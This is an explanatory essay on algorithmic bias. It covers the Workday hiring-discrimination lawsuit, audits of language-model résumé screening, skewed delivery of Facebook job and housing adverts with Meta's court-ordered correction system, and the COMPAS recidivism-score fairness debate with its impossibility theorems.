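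In the disability claim, Jill Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and use them as proxies to screen people out. Lawyers at Duane Morris include employment gaps among these signs and say Hughes has asthma and survived cancer. The claim matters because an applicant could be rejected this way without ever disclosing a disability. But Workday had argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the theory, so Lin decided a procedural question. The plaintiffs still have to show that the tools use such signs.

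In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action on race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. More than 15,000 people had joined the age collective by October. On 10 November Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to dissolve the collective. Workday argues that customers configure the software differently and make their own decisions, and that most have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin has not ruled on either request. Some news reports in June wrongly said she had already approved a class action.

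Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's account of the November filings, gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. In that account, Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also argues that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

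If these figures are right, a long series of rejections is weak evidence about the software, since applicants had the same experience where it was off. The figures also don't show that the software is fair. Most job applications end in rejection, so an individual applicant could miss even a large bias. Detecting it would require comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

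Workday may have some of this evidence, but a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that it did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had curated it.

Workday told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that it tests them rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. It also said that its technology considers only job qualifications, not race, age or disability. Ignoring these traits does not rule out disparate impact. The health-care algorithm did not use race either, and it still underrated Black patients' needs.

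### Experiments with language models

Outsiders cannot freely examine Workday's tools, but anyone can give a language model a job posting and a résumé and ask how suitable the candidate is. A language model learns to produce text by training on large amounts of existing writing. That writing may contain nothing about a particular employer's past decisions, but the model can still learn associations between jobs and groups of people from it.

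Researchers test screening systems for discrimination with a correspondence audit, a method they also use on human employers. They invent pairs of applicants who differ only in their names, which suggest different races or sexes. If one name consistently gets better ratings, qualifications cannot explain the difference.

Such audits can be much larger with language models than with human recruiters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 6,006 entry-level postings from the United States, sampled to match the employers in an earlier study of Fortune 500 firms. Each posting has four pairs of applicants, for 24,024 pairs in total. In each pair, one applicant has a Black-associated name and the other has a White-associated name, but both have the same education, employment history, age and gender. An extension adds 48,048 pairs to compare male and female names. This many comparisons can detect a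 small difference, although a name may also suggest other things, such as social class.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of the job posting in tests of six models that anyone can download and run: Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models acted as recruiters in some of its four experiments and as job seekers in others. When a posting used agentic language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness and independence, the models gave female candidates lower recommendation scores. Communal language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this.

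The study measured the effect on women as a rank-biserial correlation of 0.309. In its simplest form, this statistic is the share of comparisons in which one side scores higher minus the share in which the other side does. If there are no ties, a value of 0.309 means that one side scores higher in about 65 of every 100 comparisons and the other in about 35. The figure rose to 0.448 when the study allowed for differences between the six models. The corrected p-value was 0.00007, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

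The racial effects were larger. Non-White candidates received lower scores when postings used coded-exclusion language, which discourages some groups without naming them. The correlations ranged from 0.646 to 0.758, meaning that roughly 82 to 88 out of 100 comparisons went the same way. Models that played non-White job seekers were also less likely to express interest in these postings.

These figures measure how consistently the scores differed, not how many points the candidates lost. A small but consistent difference might not deny anyone an interview if the employer has plenty of places, but it might exclude many people whose scores are close to the cut-off. All the decisions were simulated, so the study cannot show how many real applicants lose out.

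The researchers also removed the labels that stated a candidate's demographic group, and concluded that these labels were the main cause of the bias. This makes the results harder to apply to hiring, because a résumé seldom states the applicant's race, and a model might react less to a name or a college than to an explicit label. But the study also found similar associations in the models' numerical representations of words, so the bias did not result only from how the researchers had phrased the question.

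*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the effects of an audit's design can be about as large as the demographic bias the audit is supposed to measure. Two competent audits of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one states a candidate's race and the other only implies it, or because they use different job postings. An employer cannot rely on a favourable audit if its own postings and instructions are very different from those used in the audit.

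Telling the model to be fair is the easiest remedy to try. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether changing the instructions can reduce bias, using identical résumés with male and female names. The models answer three questions about each candidate, including how qualified the person is. Using several questions is sensible because a model could rate two people as equally qualified and still treat them differently in another part of the decision. Tests should also vary the job posting, since its wording changed the scores in the *Linguistic Triggers* study. An instruction that works with a neutral posting might fail with one full of agentic language.

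A model that treats identical applicants alike may still be bad at choosing between different ones, so *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a purpose-built hiring model on both accuracy and bias. But if accuracy is measured against recruiters' decisions, a model can score well by reproducing the recruiters' prejudices.

### The rules on hiring tools

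The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check training data for possible bias and allow for human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, European applicants must rely mainly on existing discrimination and data protection law.

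In the United States, general employment law covers automated screening and still allows disparate impact claims, but the federal government has become less willing to bring them. President Trump issued an executive order against the use of disparate impact in 2025. After the Workday ruling that May, the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted that federal agencies would file few or no new disparate impact cases and that state agencies and private plaintiffs would bring more.

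Many applicants do not know that an employer used AI to screen them, which makes it harder for them to sue. Experts say this may be one reason so few lawsuits have been filed so far, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The EEOC's planned cut in record-keeping would make suing even harder.

State law could fill part of the gap. The June ruling lets people who live outside California use its employment law against Workday, because they allege that the company did the screening from inside the state. Maatman and colleagues add that a vendor can be liable under this law for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. If later courts agree, California's rules would apply well beyond the state, because many software companies are based there.

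New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has first checked the tools for bias and the employer has published a summary of the results. Applicants there can see some figures without filing a lawsuit. The results of Workday's own tests remain confidential, even from the people suing it.

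## Job and housing adverts: how Facebook's delivery system skewed its audiences

People don't apply for jobs they have never heard of, so adverts affect who applies before any screening tool is used. An employer advertising on Facebook chooses which users may see its advert, but its budget seldom covers all of them, so the platform's algorithms pick the ones who do. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of the resulting audience can be of one sex or race even when the advertiser targeted everyone.

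### How an advert reaches a person

An advertiser on Facebook writes the advert, adds an image and selects a target audience, such as all adults in the United States or a list of particular people. It also sets a budget and an objective, such as getting clicks. Each time Facebook has space to show a user an advert, its parent company Meta runs an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Advertisers usually let Meta bid on their behalf.

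The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the adverts:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the advert. The quality score rates the advert's text and image. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), the platform's measure of relevance also uses users' past feedback.

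Suppose a timber company targets a man and a woman and bids the same for both, and the model predicts that the man is twice as likely to click.

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $10 | $10 |
| Estimated action rate | 3% | 1.5% |
| Quality score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total value of the job advert | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Total value of the best rival advert | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Advert shown | Job | Rival |

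Only the man sees the job advert. Over thousands of auctions against different competing adverts, it will reach some women, but fewer women than men. The predictions may be accurate, since women may click on such adverts less often. The objective rewards clicks but does not account for the side effect that some people never learn about the job.

Skew can also arise when the model expects men and women to respond equally. If other advertisers bid more for women, an advert with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 per cent of the audience at very low budgets and under 45 per cent at high ones. An employer that spends less on a job advert could therefore reach an audience with a smaller proportion of women.

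### Audiences for eleven jobs

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. In their employment test, they advertised eleven kinds of job, using five photographs for each. The photographs showed a White man, a White woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody. All these adverts linked to real job listings and ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

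Facebook told advertisers how many men and women an advert had reached, using the sex that users gave in their profiles. It did not report race, so the researchers inferred it from location. From North Carolina's public voter records, they selected about 900,000 White voters in one set of areas, including Raleigh, and about 890,000 Black voters in another, including Charlotte. They uploaded the voters' names as their target audience. If Facebook reported a viewer in Raleigh, that viewer was probably White. About 10 per cent of deliveries went to places outside both sets, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not assign a race to these viewers.

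The audience for the lumber jobs was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent White. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 per cent Black. The audience for janitor jobs was over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. The adverts differed only in their content and the pages they linked to. They ran at the same time and competed for the same people, so rival advertising cannot explain the differences in audience.

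For housing, the researchers varied whether a home was for rent or for sale and whether it seemed cheap or luxurious. They ran each advert twice and swapped the areas from which they drew Black and White voters, so that local tastes in housing would not look like a racial difference. White users made up an estimated 27 per cent of the audience for luxury rentals and 49 per cent of the audience for cheap houses for sale. The audiences differed little by sex.

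A neutral advert that linked to Google also reached a mostly Black audience, in about the same proportion as the adverts for luxury rentals. The two groups of voters may differ in how many have active Facebook accounts, so an uneven audience alone does not prove skew. The evidence of skew is the gap of 22 percentage points between adverts aimed at the same people.

The researchers ran the adverts on the real platform but wrote them for the study, so an employer's lumberjack advert might reach a different audience. They also did not measure how many people missed out on a job or a home because of the skewed delivery.

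### Images that only software could see

The skew does not seem to have come from Facebook responding to users' clicks, for example by showing the lumber adverts to more men because men had clicked on the first ones more often than women did. When Ali and colleagues ran adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics, the audiences were skewed from the start. The researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, and the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither sex had significantly changed how often it clicked.

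The team then took five images stereotypically of interest to men and five stereotypically of interest to women, and made a copy of each that was 98 per cent transparent. Users saw the copies as white squares, but the files still contained the pictures. The researchers ran the visible and transparent versions with the same text, along with five blank images.

When the adverts targeted all US users, men made up 58 per cent of the audience for the masculine images and 44 per cent for the feminine ones. In a smaller target audience, the figures were 43 and 39 per cent. The invisible images reached about the same mix of men and women as the visible ones. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would respond. An employer's choice of photograph could therefore change who saw a job advert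 before anyone had clicked on it.

### Jobs with the same qualifications

A platform might argue that an advert for lumberjacks reaches more men because more men are qualified. American employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence with pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different shares of women.

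| Job | More women | Fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart: over 50% of drivers | Domino's: 2% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Netflix: 35% of technical staff | Nvidia: 19% of all staff |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops generally | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships generally |

The researchers ran both adverts in each pair at the same time, with the same target audience. If delivery depended only on qualifications, the two adverts should reach roughly the same share of women. The team repeated each comparison with three audiences on Facebook and on LinkedIn, a social network for professionals.

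All nine comparisons on Facebook showed a statistically significant difference. For example, the Instacart advert reached a larger share of women than the Domino's advert, and the Netflix advert a larger share than the Nvidia advert. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference. The ninth was barely significant, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the result went in the expected direction. In nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 37 per cent, so this result is weak evidence of skew.

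The LinkedIn tests could easily have missed a small skew. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from the county where each viewer lived. LinkedIn also hides counties with very few viewers, which left the sex unknown for roughly a third or more of the adverts' showings. In one run, women accounted for 54 per cent of the Instacart advert's showings and 49 per cent of the Domino's advert's, counting only showings where the viewer's sex could be inferred. That gap is in the expected direction, but a sample of 900 is too small to distinguish it from chance.

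In the first tests, the team asked the platforms to find people likely to click or apply, as an employer probably would. The team then repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, which aims only to get as many viewers as possible. The gaps became smaller, but at least two of the three comparisons for each kind of job still showed significant skew. The advertiser's choice of objective may therefore increase skew, but it does not fully explain it.

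Even with qualifications ruled out as the cause, the skew may have been legal. Imana and colleagues say it is unclear whether Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, applies to advertising platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from some claims over content that others publish. Women may have been more interested in the Instacart job, but interest is not a qualification, and women who never saw the Domino's advert could not respond to it.

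### The settlement over housing

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing adverts. It was the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to target people by protected attributes. It also alleged that Meta used these attributes itself, both to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience and to decide who received an advert.

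Meta settled immediately. The settlement text published by the Justice Department contains no admission by Meta and no finding that it broke the law. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also had to change how it delivers housing adverts, which probably mattered far more to a company of its size.

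The result was the Variance Reduction System. For each housing advert, it starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta in the past 30 days. It works out each group's share of all the advert showings, or impressions, that these people received in that time. It then compares these shares with each group's share of the impressions of the housing advert:

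Variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum covers men and women or, in a separate calculation, African American, Hispanic, White and other users. The variance here is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match, not the usual statistical variance. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent, but men receive 60 per cent of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent.

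Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Williams (2023) told the judge in *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* that Meta would use these estimates only for group totals, with privacy protections.

While an advert runs, the system repeatedly measures its variance and raises or lowers the bids for particular users. In the timber company's auction, doubling the bid for the woman would raise the job advert's total value from 0.20 to 0.35, so she would see it. The model that chooses the adjustments receives a numerical summary of each user, but not the user's race or sex. Meta's paper *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a two-week test on the live platform, in which raising bids reduced Meta's measure of excess variance. A version that could also lower bids may have worked better.

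Seldonian algorithms test a solution before they return it, whereas Meta's system corrects an advert that is already running. In the 2025 tests by Imana's team, the correction took a few hours to begin. The settlement set the share of housing adverts that must stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
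| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Under these targets, nearly a fifth of the larger adverts can exceed 10 per cent variance by race, with no limit on how far they exceed it.

Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved it. Guidehouse issued its first report in June 2023, and the company announced that the reviewer had verified Meta's compliance (Meta, 2023). The Justice Department said that Meta had to provide any information needed for this check, but according to Imana's team, Guidehouse relies on totals that Meta supplies every four months. Guidehouse can recalculate the variance from these totals, but it has little means of checking them independently.

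### Meeting the limit without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues (2025) found several ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing adverts. The targets are based on impressions, so repeat views by the same person count. For example, suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. If an advert is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, both groups receive 100 impressions and the variance is zero.

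The targets also give every advert the same weight, however many people it reaches. To see how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political adverts, assuming that housing adverts vary in size in a similar way. If Meta left the largest 19 per cent of adverts uncorrected, 78.9 per cent of impressions would escape the limit on race, compared with 19 per cent if it chose the adverts at random. The settlement allows Meta to leave out the largest adverts, but the researchers have no evidence that it does so.

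The team also tested the system on the live platform by running 36 pairs of identical adverts. They declared only one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switches the system on. None of the adverts was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing adverts. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was usually low even without the system.

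These figures probably make the system look somewhat better than it was. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts that the system had corrected, and those adverts were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The change in individual adverts is more convincing. For a hair product, the Black share of the audience fell from 60–65 per cent to 43–44 per cent when the system was on.

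The correction reduced the adverts' reach by an average of 9.82 per cent for the same budget and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 per cent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advert less. The researchers call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without any gain for the group that was behind.

The team tested a simpler method, which divided a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the great majority of tests, it reached more people in each group than Meta's system did with the same money. Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, so this method would still need checking.

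Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not cover. When the researchers declared the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was still 55–60 per cent Black, and its variance stayed above 10 per cent. They tested only one advert on three audiences, so the result may not hold for others. But it suggests Meta applied a weaker correction where it had no legal targets to meet.

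Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets, and it is unclear whether the system still runs. Anyone with an ordinary advertising account could check by repeating the paired tests. If declaring an advert as housing no longer changes its audience, Meta has probably switched the system off.

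## COMPAS: two definitions of fairness that could not both be met

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on one measure of fairness and set targets for it. There was no such agreement about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. People disputed whether it was fair because two reasonable measures led to opposite conclusions about the same people.

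COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is software sold by Northpointe, now called equivant. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on several risks, including committing another crime and failing to appear in court. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. Elsewhere, courts and parole boards have used such scores to set bail, choose sentences and decide on parole.

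Northpointe keeps the formula secret. In 2016 it told the news organisation ProPublica that the factors included education and whether the defendant had a job, but it withheld the calculations. The software collects 137 answers about each person, though equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most concern the person's needs and do not affect the risk score.

It is therefore unclear how much COMPAS relies on machine learning, if at all. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. Most tools of this kind use older statistical methods, and the review identified only one in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that relied on advanced machine learning. The dispute over COMPAS still matters for machine learning because the mathematics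 behind it applies to any risk score, however the score is produced.

### The error rates in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind its May 2016 investigation. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them within two years for a new crime, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. The analysis treated anyone with a medium or high score as flagged for risk of reoffending.

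The two-year comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 White.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |

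Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were rearrested, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) examined defendants in the same data who were not rearrested. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

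ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases in its data and found that 3.75 per cent had the wrong criminal record attached. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had also made a data-processing error when building its two-year files, so their reoffending rates are only approximate.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe said that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. Chouldechova recounts that the company argued for predictive parity, which requires the reoffending rate among flagged people to be the same in each group. That rate is the positive predictive value, or PPV. In ProPublica's counts, it was 63 per cent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 per cent for White defendants (505 of 854).

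The scores also ranked people about equally well in both groups. ProPublica found that when one of two randomly chosen defendants reoffended sooner than the other, COMPAS had put that defendant in the higher risk category about 62 per cent of the time, for Black and White defendants alike. Northpointe's own earlier study had put the figures at 67 per cent for Black defendants and 69 per cent for White defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested the scores and found that they were calibrated.

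The rearrest rates did not match exactly. Among defendants with low scores, 35 per cent of Black and 29 per cent of White defendants were rearrested. Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than White defendants with the same label, so this difference does not support the claim that the score exaggerated the danger from Black defendants.

ProPublica also found a racial disparity when it counted only high scores as a flag, as some critics thought it should have. With this stricter cut-off, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely flagged.

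ProPublica divided the number of wrongly flagged defendants by the number who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided it by the number flagged. The score wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who made up 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37 per cent of all the Black defendants it flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 White defendants, who made up 23 per cent of the White defendants who did not reoffend and 41 per cent of all the White defendants it flagged.

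### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that a score cannot meet both Northpointe's and ProPublica's definitions of fairness when one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof uses only the counts in the table.

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people:

- pN people reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them.
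- These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones.
- The number of false flags is therefore (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor grows with the base rate, so the group that reoffends more must have the higher false positive rate.

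Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. Half of group A will reoffend, compared with 30 per cent of group B. The score has a PPV of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
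| False positive rate | 40% | 17.1% |

A flag is equally reliable in the two groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in group A than if they are in the other group. In Broward County, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants, so any cut-off with equal PPV had to produce some gap in the error rates.

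A designer can choose which measure to give up. In the example, if the designer kept the PPV at 60 per cent and lowered group A's false positive rate to 17.1 per cent, the tool would miss 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent. Chouldechova estimated that the same change in Broward County would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70 per cent.

The alternative is to let the PPV differ. If both groups had error rates of 17.1 and 40 per cent, 78 per cent of flagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in at least some cases, and notes that a court could come close to it by using different cut-offs for different groups. In the United States, that might count as disparate treatment, since two people with the same score would get different labels because of race.

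### The result for scores in general

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
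- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

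(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x is above zero, dividing gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The ratio x/(1 − y) is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. If x is 0, then y is 1, which means that the score gives everyone a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict crime perfectly. If base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, but it gives a judge no information about the person in court. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of the exceptions. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so neither a better algorithm nor a return to human judgement can avoid the conflict.

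### Which definition should govern

The case for calibration starts with the judge, who does not know what a defendant will do and has only the score to go on. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score meant a higher risk in one group than in another, the judge would have a reason to treat people differently by group.

Critics of ProPublica add that a false positive rate depends on who enters the group. Suppose police arrest another 300 people from group B for trivial offences, all of them receive low scores, and none reoffends. Group B's false positive rate falls from 17.1 to 12 per cent, even though everyone else's scores stay the same. A change in police practice could therefore make a score look more or less biased.

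Another argument concerns public safety. Soon after the investigation, Corbett-Davies and co-authors argued that satisfying common definitions of fairness must, in theory, reduce public safety. If the cut-offs differed between groups, a court would release some people who are more likely to reoffend than others it detains.

The argument for equal error rates starts from the defendant's position. Someone who would not have reoffended gains nothing from the fact that the flag is usually right about other people. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that such people have done nothing to warrant higher scores than their counterparts in the other group. Chouldechova connected the error rates to punishment. If a flag raises the penalty from a fixed minimum to a fixed maximum, then among people who do not reoffend:

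Difference in average penalty = (maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

If a court jailed every flagged defendant, a Black defendant in Broward County who would not reoffend would be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a White one. She also simulated sentences for the Broward defendants using penalty ranges from Pennsylvania. Among both those who reoffended and those who did not, Black defendants received longer average sentences for all but the most serious category of offence, where the sample was small. No court used these sentencing rules.

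Equal error rates do not guarantee that anyone is better off. A court could equalise false positive rates by jailing more White defendants who would not reoffend. Imana's team found this kind of levelling down in some of Meta's adverts.

A third view is that the answer depends on what happens to people after the score flags them. Chouldechova contrasts using risk scores to impose penalties with the federal courts' use of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which helps probation officers decide whom to support and supervise. If a flag brings help, a false positive harms the person less, and a false negative may deprive someone of support. This view seems the most useful because it shifts the dispute from the meaning of "fair" to who bears which error. Someone must still make a choice about values. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and the user of a Seldonian algorithm must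 choose the definition of fairness.

Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the arguments over COMPAS, describes the choice of error measure as one of the strategies both sides used to persuade. A company can truthfully call its tool fair by choosing a definition of fairness that the tool meets.

### Rearrest as a record of crime

Both sides measured reoffending by rearrest, a proxy that may have the same label bias as the health-care score. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Many people counted as not reoffending may therefore have committed crimes that police never traced to them.

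This matters most if police catch a larger share of offenders in one group. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in each group reoffend, but police rearrest five in six of the reoffenders in group A and only half of those in group B. The recorded base rates would be 50 and 30 per cent, as in the worked example, and the whole difference would come from policing. A score calibrated to rearrests would overstate group A's risk of reoffending compared with group B's.

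*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses this objection to dispute the claim that equal treatment reduces public safety. If rearrest is a biased measure of crime, a fairer model may predict arrests less accurately without predicting crime less accurately. The paper also applies causal methods to ProPublica's data and concludes that the data contain racial bias and that common regression models make it worse.

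Their first point is sound, but it doesn't show that fairness involves no trade-off, because nobody has the record of actual crimes needed to measure one. Their second point is limited because what they call the COMPAS training dataset is ProPublica's collection of records on people whom COMPAS had already scored. These records can show what a new model would learn from such data, but not how Northpointe built COMPAS.

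*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) used the COMPAS data to test whether the risk score accounts for all of the racial difference in how soon people reoffend. It found no racial disparity within risk groups over short follow-up periods. The study suggests that unequal access to housing, work and social support may influence reoffending later, particularly among people with low scores. If so, the two-year window that ProPublica took from Northpointe's guide affects how well calibrated the score appears, and a better formula would not remove the causes of the difference.

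Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant appears in court. They also note that most studies of these tools report predictive parity but few report error rates by group. Most published findings of equal performance across races therefore concern Northpointe's definition of fairness and don't show whether the tools meet ProPublica's.

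### What officials do with the scores

A biased score harms defendants only if it changes decisions. The first randomised trial in real courts tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors, in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges had about the same false positive and false negative rates as judges who did not see it, and that this held across race and sex. They conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

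Judges can also add their own disparities. Virginia introduced a tool to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and when judges departed from its advice, they tended to give Black people longer sentences. A court that adopts a score meeting either definition of fairness may still make unequal decisions.

The finding of modest effects applies only where someone can overrule the score. Louisiana now lets a risk score alone bar prisoners from a parole hearing, so a false positive can directly lengthen a prisoner's time in prison. In April 2025, ProPublica reported that Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had lost his eligibility for parole because the state's system rated him a moderate risk. He had a clean disciplinary record as his hearing approached.

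Other countries use risk scores on a large scale. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff completed 9,420 reoffending assessments with a system called OASys in one week of January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns*. The campaign group Statewatch objects that the underlying data reflect heavier policing of poor and minority communities.

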